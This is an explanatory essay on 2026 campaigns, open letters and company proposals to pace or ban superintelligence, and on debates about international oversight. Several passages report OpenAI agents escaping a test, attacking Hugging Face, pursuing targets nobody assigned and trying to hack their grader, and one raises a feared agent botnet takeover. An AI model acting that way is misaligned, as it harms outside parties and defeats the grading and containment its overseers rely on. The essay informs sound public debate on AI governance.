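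The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did five Nobel laureates and Mike Mullen, a former head of the US military. Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama, signed alongside the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Prince Harry, Meghan and the actor Stephen Fry also signed, which brought publicity. The institute's announcement does not name the head of any leading AI company.

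White House officials held very different views. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science policy director, had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The Future of Life Institute funds Transformer's publisher.) Among the signatories, Bannon had advised Trump, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore was one of Trump's earliest supporters. Their signatures show that the issue divided Trump's allies, but not how many were on each side.

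The signatories also disagreed about whether superintelligence should ever be built. Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests he would accept it once scientists had solved the safety problem. Fry saw "simply no need" for it, and Moore called it immoral and completely unnecessary. Russell said the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" because it merely required adequate safety measures. The coalition would probably split if scientists announced that they could build superintelligence safely.

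The institute's announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, but the statement's preamble, reproduced in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" of them. A ban based on the first definition could take effect years earlier.

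### Tools for slowing down later

Employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The employees warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and forms of governance that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

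The employees who signed the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This was easy to miss. Gold (2026), for example, reported for CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that they had urged the government to slow AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considers it one of the letter's main strengths that people could sign without believing it was time to slow down.

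The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later recorded 1,324. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories worked at nearly a dozen firms. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Mowshowitz found Elon Musk's xAI conspicuously missing. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind don't appear among the prominent signatories he lists, although both had called for an international standards body.

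Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore partly evidence of what OpenAI was willing to have its staff say, as well as what the staff believed.

Outsiders can estimate what share of the eligible people signed this letter, which is unusual. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, counted the names on the first evening and compared them with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

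| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The Google figure is the least reliable. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so that total presumably covers only DeepMind, but the signatories may include staff from elsewhere in the company.

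The 96% of employees who had not signed by the first evening did not necessarily disagree with the letter. Some may not have seen it yet, and others may have worried about their careers or disliked open letters. At Anthropic, employees may instead have felt pressure to sign, since the chief executive signed and the company publicly endorsed the letter. Anthropic's higher share may reflect stronger fears about AI, but it may also mean that signing was easier there. Senior staff seem to have signed at a much higher rate than other employees, which Mowshowitz attributes to where the organisers concentrated their efforts.

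People also signed for different reasons. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Leo Gao wanted companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown in order to survive. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and looked forward to a galaxy with many artificial superintelligences.

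### Canadian lawmakers and a verified ban

ControlAI, the campaign group behind one of the British polls, also collected signatures from politicians. Its *Campaign Statement* for Canada asks the country to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. Unlike the October statement, it asks a particular government to act and mentions verification, but it doesn't say who would inspect whom or when the ban might end.

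ControlAI's Canadian campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI began in 2026, days before the government released its national AI strategy. More than 30 members of parliament and senators supported it, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The tracker names 16 of them: three Liberals, four Conservatives, an independent, seven senators and Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec. If the total includes all the Bloc's MPs, much of it reflects one party's decision. None of the 16 is a New Democrat.

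ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. Thirty supporters would be about a quarter of those briefed, or about 7% of the roughly 450 members of both houses. Neither percentage is a good measure of parliamentary opinion, because ControlAI may have approached sympathetic politicians first and some of the Bloc's MPs may never have attended a briefing. The wide range of parties is more informative, because it shows that politicians on different sides of Canadian politics could support an international ban.

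Even so, supporting negotiations is a fairly small commitment for a Canadian politician. Most of the largest AI companies are American, so Canada would give up much less than the United States under a worldwide ban.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

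Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, and that private companies should not make these decisions alone. He did not claim the work was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He wanted more coordination between AI companies and suggested that preventing a global race might require costly measures, including "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

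MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure doesn't measure support, since many of those people may have disagreed with him or scrolled past.

The replies from Coxon's colleagues are more useful evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Common Dreams reported that Samuel Marks, who works on safety at the company, said more senior employees were generally more worried. This is plausible given who signed the July letter, but it is Marks's impression rather than a survey finding.

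Hubinger agreed with much of Coxon's diagnosis but kept his job, so a resignation doesn't show how many of those who stay share the concern. Researchers may stay because they think the danger is small, or because they think it is large and would rather work on it from inside.

### Protests for a treaty

On 14 November 2026 about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They wanted Presidents Trump and Xi, who were due to meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. The movement Stop the AI Race organised simultaneous protests in about twenty cities, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. An organiser estimated the Paris crowd at about 100.

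The movement had previously directed its main demand at companies. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported that before a march on 11 July, it asked the head of every major AI company to commit to pausing frontier development if all the others credibly did the same. A treaty would also address competition between countries, which this pledge leaves open. In enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who attended the November protest, said that if Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if the United States alone slowed down, China would.

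Attendance figures are rough. Financial Express put the July crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reported just over 200. On either count, the San Francisco protest had shrunk by November, despite the attention Coxon had attracted in between. But the movement had spread to more cities, so its total attendance may have grown. Marching also takes more effort than signing an online statement, and a small crowd is compatible with the large majorities pollsters find.

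Some of the July marchers were there for other reasons, such as job losses, rising rents or environmental damage, not all of which a treaty against superintelligence would address.

### Is slowing down enough?

The declarations differ most in what would have to stop and when.

| Declaration | Whom it addresses | What would have to stop | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Nobody in particular | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
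| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US government | Nothing yet | Not applicable |
| Canadian statement, 2026 | Canadian government | Development of superintelligence, under a verified agreement | Unstated |
| Coxon's posts, September 2026 | AI companies and the public | Possibly all improvement in model capabilities | Unstated, but the ban would be temporary |
| November 2026 protests | Trump and Xi | Development of superintelligence, under a treaty | Unstated |

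Campaigners for a prohibition disagree about whether slowing development helps. In September Amodei called for slower development, and Altman and Musk said they agreed. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing the development of superintelligence would do "nothing" about the threat of extinction. He wants a coalition of countries to ban superintelligence at home and use their influence over the chip supply to stop others from building it. His proposal doesn't include a global regulator, and it would allow other AI development to continue.

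Miotti is right that delaying a dangerous system by two years makes it no safer unless people use that time well. Supporters of pacing want to use it for safety research and better oversight. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers. The commenter now thinks an extra six months might decide the outcome. If he is even partly right, "nothing" is too strong a word for what pacing would achieve. The weakness of pacing is that the July letter sets no safety goal for developers to reach before they speed up again.

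Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, called the letter progress and was glad that so many people had admitted the danger of automated AI research, but he thought the wording was far too soft. He wrote that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would close it, and would not begin a joint statement by praising its potential for better commutes. He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to the end of humanity. He would have asked for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

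Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version but thought that the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. A weaker demand attracts more senior people, but it is then harder to tell from their signatures whether they would accept a ban.

The two camps could still work together for a while, since states would need to be able to monitor AI development before enforcing either a slowdown or a ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who endorsed the Canadian call for prohibition, also became more optimistic after reading the July letter. The dispute will matter more once governments have monitoring tools and must decide how to use them.

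### Objections and replies

Vagueness is a common complaint about these letters. Fortune (2026) described the July letter as careful and "slightly vague". The policy researcher Tim Fist noted that it neither specified what governments should do nor gave lawmakers conclusive evidence of the danger. Mowshowitz agreed but thought that including either would have been a serious mistake. The October statement is also vague because it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or in which countries the public would have to approve. Its preamble gives the more modest aim of making it widely known that more and more experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

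That is a fair defence of a short letter, but it limits what anyone can claim the signatories support. A person who signed the October statement has not agreed to foreign inspectors, limits on research or airstrikes on data centres, all of which appear in the MIRI draft.

Other critics suspect the signatories' motives. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on the day of the July letter that predicting AI doom and centralising control was more dangerous, although his own chief scientist had signed the letter. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reported that some academics and practitioners suspected leading companies of trying to change the rules after losing ground. In September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused a few Silicon Valley firms of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". He was objecting to Amodei's request for looser antitrust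 rules, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), but the concern applies equally to rules that large companies help design. Gomez and Zuckerberg also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, said that democratic processes, not individual companies, should determine the pace of AI. This only partly answers the objection, because companies help write the proposals that voters and politicians consider.

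Gomez also called it extremely misleading to tell the public there is a 10% chance of extinction as though somebody had measured it. Hubinger presented his figure as a personal view, which is more honest, but readers can easily miss that qualification when the number appears in a headline. His estimate shows that he is very worried, but it doesn't establish that the risk is 10%.

The complaint that warnings about future AI distract from present harms goes back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the largest models. The journalist Ezra Klein argued that the focus should be on business models, because AI funded by advertising might become dangerously good at manipulating people no matter how fast it was developed. An article reproduced as techyes' *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms* considers this a good criticism but still supports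 the pause, because AI was advancing faster than society could absorb it. Some later signatories worry about both present and future harms. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the October statement, complained about advertising and the grooming of children by AI. But lawmakers have limited time, and a ban on superintelligence would leave those problems to other laws.

Famous names can also work against a letter. The 2023 article says that its author heavily discounted anything from Musk, the best-known supporter of that year's pause. Actors and royalty can reasonably be ignored on a technical question, but there is a better case for listening to them on whether the public should have a say, which is half of what the October statement demands. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, argued that AI developers had never asked humanity for permission. But neither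 celebrities nor the 65,000 people who chose to sign are a representative sample of humanity. The institute's poll is much better evidence of public opinion, because the pollster also counted those who disagreed.

It is hard to tell whether any of this influences governments. One reader of Mowshowitz's post expected the July letter to fail, arguing that open letters from staff work best against their own managers and that the US government does not want to give international bodies control over important technology. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because they give politicians cover to act. Miotti points out that more than 70 British parliamentarians called for a ban on superintelligence within three days of Coxon's warning. But they were backing a ControlAI-supported bill that an MP had introduced with cross-party support on the same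 day as Coxon's posts, so many may have been ready to sign before they heard of him.

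## What AI companies have said about international oversight

Since 2023, AI executives have proposed several kinds of international rules for their own industry. They can reach governments without open letters because they publish essays, brief reporters and meet presidents at summits.

### OpenAI's changing proposals

The watchdog that OpenAI proposed in May 2023 would have had real power over developers, including the power to inspect them and limit deployment. By July 2024, Altman was writing more about competition between countries. In a Washington Post article, he described a race between democratic and authoritarian visions of AI, with the United States on one side and China and Russia on the other, according to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*. He asked for better cybersecurity, more infrastructure and new models for governing AI globally. GZERO also noticed an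 undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. An international inspectorate would need China's cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with the race Altman described.

Altman made the nuclear comparison again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported him as saying that the world "may need something like an IAEA" and that this body should be able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. The IAEA itself is not good at responding rapidly, as its slow reform after the discovery in Iraq showed.

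OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) is a 13-page paper mostly about economic measures such as public wealth funds and shorter working weeks. According to a summary by gentic.news, it also recommends an international network that would evaluate models jointly and coordinate in a crisis, modelled on aviation safety institutions. Stricter controls would apply only to a narrow set of frontier models.

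In May, Lehane supported a US-led body that would have China as a member. It would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Lehane said it could resemble the IAEA, which Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* described as an agency that includes China and sets safety standards for nuclear energy, without mentioning its inspectors.

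Altman called his July version in the *Financial Times* a "simple framework". Under it, a forum of governments and independent experts would set standards and assess capabilities and risks. According to SiliconANGLE, he said the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect them from commercial pressure to race.

| Date | Source of the proposal | What the international body would do | How it could make developers comply |
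|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI's post | Inspect, audit and test projects above a threshold | Limits on deployment and required levels of security |
| July 2024 | Altman in the Washington Post | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| February 2026 | Altman in New Delhi | Coordinate internationally and respond quickly | Unspecified, beyond the comparison with the IAEA |
| April 2026 | *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* | Evaluate models jointly and coordinate in a crisis | None in the gentic.news summary |
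| May 2026 | Lehane's briefing | Set benchmarks, share information, coordinate policy | None in The Express Tribune's report |
| July 2026 | Altman in the *Financial Times* | Set standards and assess capabilities and risks | Access to the technology for those who follow the rules |

The 2026 proposals are weaker than the 2023 one. Only the July version includes a way to make anyone comply, and like Forethought's offer of cheap access, it would probably do little to persuade China.

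A standards body is much easier to create than an inspectorate, and OpenAI had suggested starting with voluntary steps in its 2023 post. It could reasonably say that its 2026 statements describe the first stage. But those statements, as reported, don't explain how a standards forum would become an agency that can inspect a data centre.

OpenAI expects global rules to develop from American ones. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) described safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as preparing the way for a national standard and then a "US-led global framework". In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, OpenAI proposes making CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, the main US government institution for frontier safety.

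The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which appears to be a commentary on this blueprint, finds a serious weakness. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model but could not block its release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A small agency would therefore provide little protection. If an international body copied this arrangement, its evaluators would have the same problem, with more governments to satisfy and probably more delays.

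### Two replies to the forum proposal

At the June summit, the companies asked governments to share some oversight responsibilities with them through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that the G7 governments accept the offer with two changes. It called for governments and civil society to help write the standards, and for the standards to be enforceable.

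Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, objected that Altman had left the United Nations out of his proposal for a forum, just as the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was about to open in Geneva. They accepted that his forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise. But they argued that a club of powerful states and companies would give no say to countries that only use AI, which would also have to live with its effects on their schools, hospitals and labour markets. Both had served on the UN advisory body on AI, which may help explain their preference for the UN.

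Chesterman and Hall proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build expertise and provide a trusted forum for information about frontier risks. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but think a coalition that included Britain, France, India, Singapore and the Gulf states could start the agency without waiting for either. They see the main conflict as one between public authority and private companies, whichever bloc a country belongs to.

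Their agency would not license every model, and they don't propose letting it stop a training run. Its enforcement powers would therefore be no stronger than those of Altman's forum, and perhaps weaker, since it would have no technology to withhold. It improves on the forum by letting companies take part in the discussion without controlling it, which matters if the forum's standards are likely to favour whoever writes them.

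### Amodei's plan to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for binding rules before he asked for a slowdown. In June 2026 he wanted the American government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Internationally, he favoured a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them. The Decoder compared this approach to Cold War strategy in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

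On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

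He thought the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He explains what the extra time is for better than the employees did in their July letter, although he presents the year or two as a judgement rather than a measured requirement.

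His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
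3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

Amodei defines pacing as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm that they have. Training would continue throughout.

Amodei was least hopeful about the third step, the only one that would involve China. He raised the possibility of a global agreement on the pace of AI development but called it "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Until there is such an agreement, he wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his ways to do this, including restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against model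 theft, and measures to stop rivals from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

A large lead would let American companies slow down without being overtaken. It would also make the third step harder, because China would be negotiating limits with countries that were trying to keep it behind. The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The accusation is unfair to his stated reasons, but it was easy to make because his plan includes export controls.

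### Who agreed, and to how much

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto. Altman went furthest, promising that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but didn't back any particular policy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

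Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would not address Amodei's main worries, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

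Mark Zuckerberg was not among the supporters Alberto named. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an undated essay on Meta's website, he treats "balance of power" as the foundation of safety. He wants many people to have superintelligence and objects to centralised control, as he did on the day of the July letter. He also says he doesn't understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it.

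This last point is a fair challenge to his rivals. The rest of his argument depends on whether widely shared AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. If one person with a superintelligent assistant could cause a pandemic, millions of others with the same assistant might not be able to stop it in time. An international inspectorate also need not concentrate power as much as Zuckerberg fears, since inspectors could leave the technology with many companies, while a single joint project would put it in one place.

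Advocates of open models, which anyone can download, make a related argument. Clem Delangue is chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, he said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety and that he wanted it solved "in the open, collaboratively, with broad access to AI for every defender", Common Dreams reported. Researchers can examine an open model without asking the developer's permission, which helps with oversight, but no agency can recall the model after its release.

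### The second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) said American legislation should include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He still wanted coordination with China alongside export controls, but most of the new detail concerns domestic law.

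The speed limit, the most specific part, would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a forecasting model built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, to estimate the resulting delays. Even if the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain.

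Two months is about one waiting period, a small gain for a rule that developers would resist. Lifland supports the rule anyway and would make the wait longer. His larger disagreement with Amodei is about China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risk very small, which would leave much less for an international body to do.

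In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out a gap in Amodei's reasoning. The fear that authoritarian states would develop superintelligent AI first is an objection to a pause by one company or country, but it doesn't apply to a pause that includes everyone. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support a pause of that kind. The answer would show whether Amodei opposes a prohibition treaty in principle or just doubts that anyone could negotiate one.

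### Alexandr Wang's warning

Even Meta's leaders have said different things. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. The day before, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that mathematicians were still checking the proof.

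Wang argued that if AI can help prove the Riemann Hypothesis, it is intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and mainly lacks specialised know-how, infrastructure and time to experiment. He reasoned that AI research demands less intellect than the proof did, so AI could soon do that research without people. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports his conclusion that unlimited self-improvement would be very hard to control. He called it lazy thinking to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only remaining problem.

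The argument depends on its first step, and the proof was a day old. Even if the proof is correct, the missing know-how could take years to acquire. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but an AI experiment may need weeks of computing before anyone knows whether the idea worked.

Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) noted that Wang did not say what the industry should change. He also named no international arrangement. Hours earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been more specific, suggesting that AI companies agree on common limits that depend on how well researchers can understand and supervise their models.

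Readers on social media questioned whether Wang was the right person to give this warning. Meta had invested about $14.3 billion in his company, Scale AI, in 2025 and hired him to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. He replied the next day that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety. He added that Zuckerberg had asked all AI companies, including Meta, to devote the vast majority of their compute to serving people rather than to AI that improves itself. That request could become a rule setting a minimum share of compute, but Wang didn't suggest what the share should be or who should check that companies meet it.

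### Why critics suspect the companies' motives

Calling for global rules could benefit a company in several ways. A treaty is years away, so supporting one requires little of the company now and gives politicians a reason to put off national laws. Audits and licences are a heavier burden for a startup than for a company with billions in revenue. A company that warns its product might overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

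Karpf (2026) makes this case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, though he thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In his view, all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. They would also require rivals to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

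Karpf is most persuasive on embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to admit those supervisors and can fine banks heavily. An evaluator invited by a company has no such backing. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs with salaries of around $400,000, so an evaluator who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. Evaluators who earned as much would depend on the same funders who have invested in the company. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. Amodei does want governments to make evaluators compulsory, which would give them legal backing but would not solve the problem of pay.

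The public offering is less conclusive evidence of Amodei's motives. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei used the occasion to talk about the risks of AI. Eleven days later he published the second essay, which proposed more specific restrictions than the first. If he had wanted only to promote the share sale, he would have had little reason to continue afterwards, although a listed company still benefits when its share price rises.

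The charge of favouring incumbents rests on a policy's effects, whatever anyone privately believes. Some bills try to spare small developers by covering only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether these exemptions free them from extra costs. Pacing has a similar effect even if every company slows down equally, because the leading company stays ahead.

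Ricky Ho, a fund manager in Singapore quoted by Common Dreams, said that clear rules reduce uncertainty and make it easier to invest, as they have in aerospace and pharmaceuticals. A company may therefore want regulation for ordinary business reasons, and the regulation may still be good for everyone else.

### "Regulatory nihilism" and present harms

The sharpest complaint about delay was aimed at OpenAI's April paper. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called it "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). He argued that the paper's ideas would change society fundamentally and need years of hard political work, so publishing them would not be enough to make them happen. On this reading, OpenAI gets credit for having a plan while remaining free of rules. Leicht thought it would be better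 for the industry to redirect its political money and lobbying skills towards the same ideas.

Soribel Feliz, a former adviser in the US Senate, said that people had already proposed all the ideas in OpenAI's paper at nine Senate forums on AI in 2023 and 2024. Lucia Velasco, who used to lead AI policy at a UN office, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the outcome of the discussion. But Feliz agreed with the company that American institutions were falling behind, and Velasco thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously as an attempt to set the agenda. OpenAI had called the ideas a starting point for others to refine or challenge, which commits it to very little.

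In the arguments about Hugging Face, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to reports of "rogue" AI, much as earlier critics complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. OpenAI had directed the models to score well on a hacking test and given them tools for it. Khlaaf blamed faulty rewards and the known limits of sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run such tests. If she is right, existing law might be enough to deal with much of the problem. Karpf cites Lina Khan, who argues that the Federal Trade Commission could be much more aggressive in holding companies liable for the harm their products cause.

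A security failure can also be a warning about more capable models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute stressed that the AI attacked another company without anyone misusing it. His explanation is compatible with Khlaaf's. Regulators could penalise poor containment now while governments negotiate about stronger systems, and in this case the same testing rules would help with both present and future harms.

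### Where the companies put their political weight

If companies support distant rules to avoid near ones, they would praise an international body while opposing national and state laws. OpenAI's record partly fits this pattern. The political group Leading the Future, which promotes policies friendly to the AI industry, campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act on AI safety. Goldman reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the group's biggest donor and that people consider Lehane a force behind it.

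Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI also accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, while legislators were debating it. He alleged that the company used its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext for targeting critics, including Encode. Calvin is a party to that dispute, so his account should be treated with some caution. He also praised OpenAI, welcoming the April paper's suggestions on auditing and incident reporting.

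OpenAI's blueprint later treated SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as an emerging consensus on which to build federal law. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have decided that these laws were mild enough to accept and useful for preventing stricter ones. A donation is not evidence for one explanation over the other. Brockman's donation is also not company policy, and a donor may support a political group without sharing all its aims. It would be more informative to compare the exact clauses that OpenAI asked legislators to weaken with its public statements from the same week.

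Amodei's record fits the theory less well. He publicly fought a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI without a federal law to replace state rules. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the second essay, he says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. These positions would soon expose Anthropic to more rules and liability.

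Anthropic may still want an advantage. It can afford to follow different rules in each state more easily than a startup can, and the three bills on chip controls that Amodei supports would slow its Chinese competitors. When a policy serves both safety and profit, his support for it doesn't show whether he cares about one or both. His motives would be easier to judge if he backed a rule that would end Anthropic's lead, such as a halt for everyone until rivals had caught up on safety.

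Amodei answers the suspicion by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and has argued for regulation even when critics accused it of hype or regulatory capture. He thinks a successful company can start a "race to the top", because rivals copy responsible practices when job candidates and customers ask for them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's efforts to stay in front also make others race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

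## Whether companies can be trusted to regulate themselves

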